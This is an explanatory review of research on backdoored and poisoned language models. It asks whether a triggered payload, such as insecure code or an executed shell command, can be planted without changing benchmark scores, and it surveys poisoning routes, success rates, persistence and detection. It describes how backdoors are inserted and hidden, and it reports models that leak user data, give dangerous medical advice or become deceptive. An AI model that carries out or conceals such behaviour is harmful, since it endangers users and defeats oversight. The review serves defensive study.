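# Can a language model be trained to misbehave in one narrow way without its benchmark scores changing?

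## What a hidden behaviour is and how it is measured

A coding assistant might write sound code for almost every request, but write code that runs correctly and has a security hole whenever a request names one particular client. Security researchers call this kind of behaviour a backdoor. Someone has trained it into the model, and it appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The harmful output or action that the trigger produces is the payload, and an input without the trigger is a clean input.

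The assistant in this example runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers and customers judge such models largely by capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that score what a model can do, such as answering questions or writing working code. A backdoor that didn't change those scores would pass a check that many people rely on. Experiments can test whether an attacker can achieve this, but the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenters choose to count.

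### Two behaviours in one model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the definition in one line, and build on it a scanner that tries to recover unknown triggers. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. A language model assigns a probability to every possible y, and a backdoored model follows a conditional policy, with one distribution for each case:

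p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if T is not in x

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour, which is usually malicious. Since p_t is a distribution, the trigger need not work every time. The definition does not guarantee that p_b matches what an honestly trained model would have done, so the attacker has to train for that too. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives the attacker's training objective as the sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers on clean examples and one for failing to produce the payload on triggered examples. A factor λ sets the balance between them.

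A test made only of clean inputs therefore samples p_b and never p_t. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this in image recognition. In *BadNets*, they trained a classifier of handwritten digits to give the wrong label whenever a small bright mark appeared in one corner of the image. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a normally trained network, and it mislabelled more than 99% of the marked images. They assumed a customer who accepts a network if its accuracy on a held-out validation set is high enough. The backdoored network passes this check because no image in the set carries the mark.

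Gu and his co-authors defined the trigger as any property of the input that a yes-or-no function can pick out, so it need not be a string of characters. Later work has relied on this broader definition. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) backdoors speech models so that one person's natural voice sets off the payload, with no sound added to the recording. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare string of symbols with an ordinary string, a file path containing the name of an AI company. Somebody has to plant the rare string where the model will read it, but the victim's own machine may supply the ordinary path, which would leave the attacker less to do once the model is in use.

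Data poisoning means adding examples to training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It does not have to involve a trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST 2025) separates backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model on everything, and from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it is meant to cause a large drop. If a coding model has learned to write insecure code on every request, any test for security flaws can catch it on ordinary prompts, but a benchmark that only checks whether the code works may still give it full marks.

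### The stages of training, and the ways in

Developers build an assistant or agent in stages, and the pipeline that Hu and colleagues ran from start to finish roughly shows the relative sizes of those stages.

Hu and colleagues first pretrained their model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They then made the raw model useful through three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on more than 140,000 example inputs with the desired outputs. Next came preference training, which uses pairs of answers marked better and worse. They used a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 9,369 pairs, which makes the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted 200 command-line tasks, a program scored the attempts,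 and training made the high-scoring kind more likely. The result was an agent whose output a computer executes as shell commands.

Pretraining text is the largest of these ingredients and the hardest to vet. Developers scrape it from many public sources. NIST points out that a published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, so anyone who later acquires one of the domains can change the text used to train the next model. The attacker in the experiment by Hu and colleagues can interfere only by adding documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of the corpus, and doesn't know the model's architecture, its later training or the format in which users will talk to it.

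An attacker can also poison fine-tuning data, since both example answers and human preference ratings may come from large numbers of outside contributors. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a well-meaning user may train on poisoned data without knowing it. A third method is to train a backdoored model privately and publish the checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, on a platform such as Hugging Face, where others download it and build on it. The attacker can instead publish a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. Li and colleagues used LoRA for all their data-poisoning attacks.

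An attacker who publishes a checkpoint chooses every training example and can test the backdoor before release, while one who plants web pages controls only a small part of the data and cannot control what the developer does next. A success rate measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Three rates

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) expresses it as a percentage. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which the model produces the payload. Papers use different names for this rate, and *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) calls it the false positive rate. The clean benchmark score is the share of clean tasks that the model gets right.

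In a hypothetical test, a coding model receives 200 prompts that contain the trigger and 200 that do not. The payload is a particular security flaw. A second model, trained identically but without the poisoned data, serves as the comparison.

| | Poisoned model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts answered with the flaw (attack success rate) | 164 of 200 = 82% | 6 of 200 = 3% |
| Clean prompts answered with the flaw (false trigger rate) | 7 of 200 = 3.5% | 5 of 200 = 2.5% |
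| Clean prompts solved correctly (clean benchmark score) | 136 of 200 = 68% | 139 of 200 = 69.5% |

The second column matters because ordinary models write insecure code too, so most of the 3.5% is not caused by the backdoor. The 1.5-point gap in the benchmark score amounts to three prompts out of 200, and with that many prompts, chance alone moves a score of this size by about three points in either direction. Small test sets also make estimates of false triggers imprecise. Even if the flaw had never appeared on the 200 clean prompts, a true rate of up to 1.5% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* had only 28 trigger-free samples for measuring this in one of its tasks, where even zero false triggers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

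A success rate can be misleading without its baseline, as the results of Li and colleagues show. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse requests containing a trigger word, and it did so 94.5% of the time. The original model had refused only 0.21% of the same inputs, so the training clearly created a backdoor. They also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It complied with 89.8%, but the original model already complied with 83.2%, so the increase was only 6.6 percentage points.

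A cue can change a model's behaviour even when no attacker trained the model to respond to it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases on neutral prompts and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The security firm thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to do this, and suspects a side effect of training it to follow official political values. So when a model behaves differently in the presence of a cue, that is evidence of a conditional policy but doesn't show that anyone intended it.

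Measuring a hidden behaviour also requires deciding what counts as the payload. A fixed command is easy to detect. Hu and colleagues searched each output for the command, then had another language model check a sample of the matches. It classified 98.5% of those for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare one as commands that would actually run. Identifying insecure code takes more judgement. CrowdStrike used a language model for this, and on 85 answers that a human had also rated, it was 91% accurate in spotting vulnerable code. That error rate is tolerable when the trigger changes the rate of vulnerable code by 80 percentage points, but less so when the change is only eight points.

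### One attempt or thirty-two

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the software draws each one at random from the model's probability distribution. Hu and colleagues therefore drew 32 answers to every prompt and reported pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@1 is the share of individual answers that contain the payload. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains it.

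The chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds can be far higher than the chance that a single attempt does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all 32 fail with probability (1 − p)^32, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^32. This is 27.5% for p = 1%, 80.6% for p = 5% and 96.6% for p = 10%.

In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, with 4 billion weights, the ordinary trigger produced the payload on 50.9% of attempts at the end of training, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. For the rare string, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. Applying the formula to 1.8% gives 44%, not 10.5%, because the formula assumes that every prompt is equally susceptible. Here, all the successes came from about a tenth of the prompts, on which roughly one attempt in six succeeded.

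Pass@k comes from the testing of code-writing models, where a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts passes its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. They show three problems on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 36%, and putting that average into the formula for 32 attempts gives practically 100%. Working out each problem separately gives 100%, 99.7% and 14.8%, a mean of 71.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that plugging an estimated one-attempt rate into the formula is biased in any case. They draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c that succeed, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success. (C(n, k)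 is the number of ways to choose k items from n.)

The right figure depends on the payload. Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one execution. Krčo and colleagues reason similarly about a fraudulent bank transfer, where a single activation is enough, but point out that an attacker who wants to distort what someone says gains a little from each altered sentence and so cares about the rate per attempt. For insecure code, the choice depends on whether one vulnerability is enough for the attacker. False triggers should be measured the same way as true ones. In the poisoned agents, the payload appeared without the trigger on at most 0.06% of attempts, but on up to 1.0% of prompts when all 32 attempts were counted.

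### What the words have to mean

A test has to check that a behaviour is narrow both in when it appears and in what it does. The false trigger rate must be no higher than the rate at which an unpoisoned model does the same thing, and the training must not have made the model harmful on unrelated tasks. Attack success rate does not measure this harm, which can only be tested with prompts from outside the trained task.

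Benchmark scores are intact if they differ from those of an unpoisoned model with the same training by no more than chance and variation between training runs would produce. The result can depend heavily on which scores are checked. Krčo and colleagues backdoored Whisper-medium, a speech transcription model, so that it produced the payload on 90.2% of the target speaker's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. A buyer might overlook the rise in the model's word error rate from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings that also supplied training data. But the rate nearly doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%, on FLEURS, which was not used to train the attack. An average can also hide a larger loss in one category. One of the traffic-sign classifiers that Gu and colleagues backdoored fell from 90.0% to 87.1% in overall accuracy, but from 88.3% to 76.3% on speed-limit signs.

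A backdoor is persistent if, after further training that the attacker does not control, its attack success rate stays well above the unpoisoned model's rate on the same prompts with the same number of attempts. The claim is stronger when that training is more likely to remove a backdoor. The rate can fall, since a backdoor that drops from 90% to 5% may still be useful to an attacker who needs it to work once.

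Detection is the hardest of the four to define, because results depend on what the defender already knows. In the stricter version, the defender must identify the poisoned data, the backdoored model or the harmful output without knowing the trigger or the payload. A method that needs examples of triggered inputs solves an easier problem, though it may still be useful. In both cases, a detection rate needs to be accompanied by a false alarm rate measured on clean models or clean data, because a scanner that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

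## Three answers, and the points on which they part

Researchers who study language model backdoors broadly agree that an attacker can add one. They disagree about what a developer or customer would notice afterwards, and about how far a result from one test model applies to others. Some say that an attacker can add a narrow harmful behaviour without changing the benchmark scores, and that no capability benchmark could reveal it. Others accept that the scores may stay the same but expect other changes, either in how the model answers unrelated questions or in its internal workings. More recent work suggests that the outcome depends on how the behaviour was added and what training followed, and that results from one setup therefore don't apply to another.

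### Benchmarks never contain the trigger

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a command-line agent through its pretraining text. They write that a capability evaluation on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present". That sentence combines two claims that need different support.

One answer is that a benchmark cannot reveal the misbehaviour, because inputs without the trigger produce only the baseline behaviour. Using harder tasks, or more of them, would not help. This is less true for broader triggers. If the trigger were any request for code in a popular language, many benchmarks would contain it.

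Training on poisoned data could have lowered the benchmark scores, since it changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary work. But the damage should be small, because the poisoned data is a tiny share of the text and the rest of the training pushes the model towards normal behaviour on clean inputs.

A backdoor might outlast further training for a similar reason. Clean post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so they never pair it with a harmless answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that when documents state the link between trigger and payload as a fact, the model is left with something like a belief. Later training can teach the model to use tools in a new format without contradicting that belief.

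They are almost as pessimistic about screening the training data. A small amount of poisoned data is enough, so a filter would have to catch nearly all of it, and ordinary prose has few features a filter could detect. They distrust tests made before release but have considerable trust in supervision during use, and they recommend watching what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually execute a particular command, and the operator can restrict which commands it may run, require approval for risky ones or screen each action first.

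How far that trust is justified depends on the payload, which in their case was a fixed command. They say they haven't shown that an attacker could as durably train a coding agent to insert a subtle vulnerability suited to each codebase it edits, and they call this an open problem. The strongest evidence for a hidden, lasting backdoor is therefore limited to a memorised string. An attacker may find it harder to train a model to write insecure code, although that code would also be harder to recognise than a fixed command.

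### The behaviour leaves other marks

The opposing argument starts from the premises that a model's behaviours may not be separate from one another and that any rule it learns must be stored somewhere in its weights.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that models they trained to write insecure code also gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment and argue that different harmful behaviours "seem to be interlinked". One hypothesis they discuss is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harm, so training on insecure code strengthens features that also produce other harmful behaviour. They also suspect that apparent intent matters, because they did not see similar misbehaviour when users in the training data explicitly asked for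 insecure code, for example for teaching. One interpretation is that the model learns to act like the sort of assistant that would secretly insert flaws into a user's code, and behaves like that assistant in other contexts too.

Betley and colleagues present this as a danger, not as a way to catch backdoors. But if the effect is general, an attacker who wants only insecure code may get a model that also misbehaves in conversation. A tester could then notice something wrong by asking ordinary questions, without knowing that a trigger exists.

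The Microsoft team behind the trigger scanner looks for signs of a backdoor inside the model. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), they accept that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, but give three reasons to think these models still differ systematically from clean ones. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and a defender can get them to print fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes less random. Third, incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too, so a defender may not need to find the exact one.

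If this is right, the defender can get candidate triggers from the model instead of guessing an arbitrary string. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Open-ended insecure code is harder for the scanner because there is no single output.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces that don't depend on a trigger. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, even on unrelated text. Comparing them with the original model's activations can reveal what the training was about. The paper suggests the shift occurs because the model overfits to whatever all the training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift, which fits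 this explanation but also limits when the method works.

### It depends on how the behaviour went in

According to Microsoft's summary, earlier work at Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. A 2026 replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the experiment with openly available Llama models and got results that varied with choices that might seem incidental. These included the optimiser, which uses a model's errors to adjust its weights, and whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first written out its reasoning, which the experimenters then deleted. The results also depended on the model and on the kind of training used to remove the backdoor. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original report.

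According to the replication, the earlier work left out some removal methods that would probably have succeeded, and durable backdoors may be harder to install than people had concluded. The replication does not claim that the earlier work was wrong. More generally, any experiment varies a few things and fixes many others, often for convenience. If changing one of the fixed choices reverses the result, the experiment shows what can happen in one setup but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

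The same doubt applies to detection. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues study "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it. Researchers usually add the flaw after all the normal training, and some worry that this makes it unrealistically easy to find. According to the paper's subtitle, how well interpretability methods perform "strongly depends on training methodology".

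Arcadia Alignment makes a related complaint in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note. Several of the altered models the group examined do well on a standard test of general knowledge but have become worse at following instructions, and some repeat passages from their training documents when asked unrelated questions. The group concludes that such models may be poor stand-ins for realistic ones. One commenter found most of this evidence weak, because many of the models had been trained to play unusual characters and could be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The leaked passages are harder to explain this way, and other researchers replied that they had seen similar leakage in many public test models, including backdoored ones.

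### Where they agree and where they conflict

The three answers are largely compatible. A statement about clean benchmark scores and a statement about memorised data can both be true of the same model. The rates that Hu and colleagues report for clean inputs also wouldn't reflect bad medical advice.

Even harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training task can stay hidden. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original paper on this effect, included models trained to write insecure code only in response to a trigger, and these were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can happen without anyone designing a trigger. When they mixed the harmful examples with benign ones, or trained on benign ones afterwards, the models could look harmless on the standard questions but still misbehave when a question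 resembled the harmful training data, for instance by asking for the answer as code. A tester who relies on spread to expose a bad model may therefore miss it, as may one who relies on benchmarks.

One disagreement is over what the internal traces mean. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft treat leaked training data as a property of backdoored models that defenders can use. Arcadia Alignment treats this kind of leakage as a sign that researchers built their test models crudely. Both could be right about the models they examined, but only the Microsoft interpretation gives defenders reason to expect the same leak from a careful attacker's model. The Microsoft researchers also assume that the backdoor was added through supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well the scanner would detect one planted in pretraining text.

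Predictions about larger models also conflict. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the small ones they trained, because the attack grew stronger with model size across the sizes they tested. The Llama replication provides weak evidence that the smaller model retained its backdoor better. These results may not directly contradict each other, since one backdoor came from pretraining and the other from fine-tuning, but neither is a safe basis for a general rule about size.

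### Five points that would decide between them

The most direct test is to compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an unpoisoned model. A clear loss would count against the claim that benchmarks miss the planted behaviour, at least for that method of planting it. Equal scores would be weaker evidence than they seem, because people who expect the training to leave traces outside the scores also predict them. A loss with only some training methods would support those who distrust results from a single setup. The choice of benchmark also matters. Betley and colleagues saw a marked difference on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a buyer who looked only at coding scores would have missed it.

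When the payload is insecure code, it also matters whether tests and reviewers detect the flaws. Unlike benchmarks, they check what the model writes in real use, where the trigger does occur. If they reliably catch the flaws, the failure of benchmarks to detect the payload is a smaller problem. If they usually miss the flaws, the problem is worse than Hu and colleagues suggest, because checking the agent's actions would offer little protection against this payload. If catch rates differed greatly between kinds of flaw, no single study could settle the question.

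The prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour show how far it has spread. If the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, with no trigger and no resemblance to the training data, that would strongly favour those who expect the training to leave other marks. If it gives harmful answers only to prompts close to the trigger or the training context, the behaviour has spread but remains hidden from a tester who doesn't know where to look. A model that showed no spread even with the trigger present would be the best example of a truly narrow behaviour. If the same payload spread or stayed narrow depending on what else was in the training data, the people who say "it depends" would be right on this point.

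The replication contributes most on whether a backdoor survives later training. A backdoor that lasted through many kinds of training, in several model families, would support the view that developers cannot count on removing it by accident. If ordinary training usually removed it, a hidden behaviour would mainly be a danger in models that nobody trains further. Mixed results favour the view taken in the replication, but they need careful interpretation because a backdoor can stop working without being gone. In some of the replication's models, training the model to talk like a pirate suppressed the payload, and training it to talk normally again restored it.

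The remaining question is whether a backdoor can be detected without knowing its trigger. The strongest evidence for the Microsoft researchers' view would be a scanner that finds backdoors other people planted by methods its designers had not seen, with few false alarms on clean models. If it found only backdoors its designers had made, critics could still object that the traces it detects come from the way researchers build test models. If scanners failed even with the weights and plenty of computing time, defenders would have to rely on screening training data and watching what the model does.

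## Do capability benchmarks register the behaviour?

A planted behaviour can change a benchmark score if some items contain the trigger, or if the training that planted it made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Arithmetic is enough to work out how much triggered items could change the score, but only an experiment can measure damage to ordinary performance. The most thorough experiment is the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, because they trained unpoisoned models alongside the poisoned ones and tested both after every stage.

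### What one triggered item can do to a score

Suppose that a share q of a benchmark's items contains the trigger. The expected score is then

score = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · triggered accuracy

where the two accuracies are the shares of trigger-free and triggered items that the model gets right. Compared with a model that has the same clean accuracy and no backdoor, the score changes by q · (triggered accuracy − clean accuracy). Both accuracies lie between 0 and 100%, so the expected change can never exceed q.

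If one item in a 1,000-item benchmark contains the trigger, a model that gets 70% of clean items right and always fails the triggered one has an expected score of 0.999 × 70% + 0.001 × 0% = 69.93%, a drop of 0.07 points. At most, the trigger can lower the score by 0.1 points, when the model would otherwise have got that item right. The standard error of the score (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. The usual 95% margin is twice that, 2.8 points, which is about 28 times the largest drop the trigger could cause. About 41 of the 1,000 items would have to contain the trigger for the expected drop to be as large as the margin.

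A tester can reduce the chance error by giving both models the same items, because the part that comes from some items being hard for both models cancels out. But two separately trained models disagree on many items for reasons unrelated to a trigger. If they disagreed on 100 of the 1,000 items, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores would still be about two points.

A benchmark that checks only the code's output gives working insecure code the same marks as working secure code. A model trained to write insecure code when the prompt contains a trigger can therefore keep the same score even if every benchmark item contains that trigger.

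Trying prompts at random is a slow way to find a trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of the prompts a tester draws, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing the trigger at least once, this must be 5%, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, n is about 3/p. The tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand, and about three million for one that appears in one in a million.

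Even when a prompt contains the trigger, the model may not produce the payload. If it does so on a share s of triggered attempts, the tester needs about 3/(p · s) prompts to see the payload once. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, s was 50.9% for the ordinary trigger and 1.8% for the rare string, so the tester would need about 6/p and 167/p prompts respectively. p also depends on whose prompts the tester samples. A file path containing an AI company's name may turn up every day on that company's machines but almost never in a public test set.

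### The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned

Clean benchmarks could not have exposed the payload in these agents because q was zero. The experiment could still test whether the poisoning had damaged anything else.

Hu and colleagues used the Qwen3 architecture with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. At each size they tried both triggers and two kinds of poisoned document. One kind states the link between trigger and payload as a fact, and the other imitates conversations in which an assistant acts on it. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which made 36 poisoned models, and compared these with one unpoisoned model of each size. All 39 models went through the same clean post-training.

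After pretraining, the researchers averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights scored 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%, and the gap was under one point at the other sizes too. After reinforcement learning, the final stage, they tested the agents on 300 plain-English requests for shell commands. The 4-billion-weight agents trained on the fact-stating documents got the first token of the command right on 67.2% of requests and the whole command exactly right on 11.5%. The unpoisoned agent scored 64.6% and 11.9%.

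The post-trained agents never produced the payload on those 300 requests. They produced it without the rare string only when Hu and colleagues removed the string from prompts written to test it, and then in at most 0.06% of answers. The unpoisoned models never produced the payload, even on triggered prompts, so the poison caused the poisoned models to produce it.

The backdoor's effectiveness varied widely. The table gives results for the fact-stating documents at the 0.1% poison rate. Most figures are Pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 answers contained the payload. The last column gives the share of single answers that contained it. Each figure is a mean over three runs. For the finished agent, the lowest and highest runs are in brackets.

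| Trigger | Weights | Pass@32 after pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single answers, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |
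| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |

In every row, success rose during supervised fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data was clean. Hu and colleagues explain that a raw model hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts, and that the backdoor emerges once it has. Even a developer who somehow knew the trigger could therefore get a misleading result by testing before fine-tuning. In the three largest models with the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% straight after pretraining, but all three finished above 87%.

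The ordinary trigger did not depend on particular file paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the payload at least once on 92.0% of prompts with paths it had never seen, and on 92.2% of those with paths from the poisoned documents. The trigger is therefore a family of paths, which makes p larger for anyone whose machine contains them.

The rare string gave much weaker results, and even at the largest size one of the three runs reached only 3.8%. Placing the string at a random point in the request rather than in a block of context made little difference (12.5% against 10.5%). The imitation conversations did worse still, leaving the finished 4-billion-weight agents at 0.0% with the rare string and 3.2% with the ordinary path.

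Lower poison rates weakened the attack further. For the largest model and the rare string, Pass@32 in the finished agent was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single run. The 20.0% is from the most successful of three runs at that rate, which averaged 10.5%, so the fall looks steeper than it would from the average. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. At the lowest poison rate, the attack succeeded on about 14 prompts in 1,000, and only 0.07% of single answers contained the payload.

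None of the agents trained with the ordinary trigger at low rates, with at most 2,500 poisoned documents, produced the payload by the end of training. The attack that reached 92.7% therefore has no successful low-rate version at any model size, though the largest model was tested only with 250 poisoned documents. In another single run, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on its own smaller corpus with a poison rate of 0.025% reached 20.8% with the rare string, five times the average for that size at 0.1%. Because runs differ this much, the low-rate results show that a backdoor can survive but give little evidence of how often it does.

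The clean scores need similar caution because they are averages, which would dilute a small loss confined to the models with the strongest backdoors. The 58.5% covers all twelve of the largest poisoned models, including the six trained on imitation conversations, whose backdoors hardly worked. The figures after reinforcement learning are more relevant because they cover only the fact-stating documents, but they still combine the strong ordinary trigger with the weak rare string.

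### Other scores before and after poisoning

Two earlier pretraining studies agree with Hu and colleagues but provide less evidence that readers can check. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports no significant benchmark differences between poisoned and unpoisoned models of up to 7 billion weights, but the accompanying table lists scores only for the unpoisoned models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats two of its attacks in a 1-billion-weight model and describes that model's behaviour without the trigger as similar to the original model's.

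In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to build roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the attack, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, label them as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. For most of the models, they poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples. For each configuration, they also fine-tuned a control on the same data without the poison.

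*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller dose of poisoned data, fine-tuning 12 models on 1,000 harmless examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to work a chosen name, place, animal or year into one type of creative writing. The writing task itself brings out the behaviour, without a trigger phrase.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on poisoned medical answers, with no trigger, so that it would discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations or order needless tests. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned three agents to send out users' stored personal data when a request touched on certain subjects.

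| Study | Compared with | Test | Comparison model → poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Unpoisoned model, one run | Mean of five multiple-choice tests | 58.3% → 58.5% |
| Same, finished agent | Unpoisoned model, one run | Exact shell command | 11.9% → 11.5% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Clean fine-tune | Mean of four multiple-choice tests | Within about 2.5 points |
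| Same | Clean fine-tune | TruthfulQA alone | Changes of up to 10 points |
| Sun and colleagues | Original model | Three multiple-choice tests, 12 models | Mean change of 1.0 point in either direction; extremes −2.4 and +3.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, vaccines | Clean fine-tune | MedMCQA, medical exam questions | 73.58% → 69.88% |
| Same, drugs | Clean fine-tune | PubMedQA, questions on research abstracts | 67.70% → 61.20% |
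| Same, needless tests | Clean fine-tune | PubMedQA | 61.60% → 64.30% |
| Zhang and Pei, smallest model | Original model | MT-Bench, written answers marked out of 10 | 7.89 → 7.82 |

Yang and colleagues describe their clean and poisoned models as performing at the same level, but two of their nine comparisons show losses of more than three standard errors. The larger loss, 6.5 points on PubMedQA, is less convincing because their three clean fine-tunes, each trained for a different task, already differed by about six points on that test. The poisoned drug model scored almost the same as the lowest of them. The smaller loss, on MedMCQA, is probably real, because the clean fine-tunes scored within 1.3 points of one another and the poisoned vaccine model scored 2.5 points below the lowest.

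The change in exam scores is also small compared with the change in behaviour. GPT-4o recommended vaccines for 99.5% of patient notes after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. A hospital that looked only at exam scores might miss this change, though it would notice at once if it asked the model about vaccines.

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence that a benchmark can register poisoning. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors for harmful compliance lowered TruthfulQA accuracy and the negative-writing backdoors raised it, while scores on the other three tests changed by about 2.5 points or less. They suggest that defenders could monitor TruthfulQA for signs of tampering.

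A buyer would struggle to detect the shift, because it is visible only next to a clean fine-tune of the same model on the same data. The defender Hughes and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper has no trusted reference model and no training data. Without those, a score ten points higher might just mean the model is better. A developer who trains on data from several suppliers could detect the shift more easily, by leaving out one supplier's data at a time and comparing the resulting scores.

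The shift may also result from crude attacks. A companion post by the same researchers, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that simple fine-tuning methods often damage models enough to make them undeployable. The researchers also tried a subtler method, which did worse. It added a penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour on clean inputs. In one model with 8 billion weights, this cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 78% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and the backdoor did not work.

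In these studies, scores changed clearly when at least 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, but not when the poisoned share was 1% of fine-tuning data or 0.1% of pretraining text. The size of the poisoned share is a plausible explanation, but the studies also used different models, payloads and benchmarks, and none varied the share while tracking clean scores closely enough to test it.

Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the originals, so their results can't separate the effect of the poison from that of the harmless examples in the same training data. Nearly half of their 36 scores went up. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose in nine of the 12 models, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell in nine. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could produce both patterns.

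### What unchanged scores establish

Finding no difference between two models' scores is weaker than showing they are equal. To show equality, a tester decides how large a difference would matter, say two points, and then checks that every difference compatible with the data is smaller than that.

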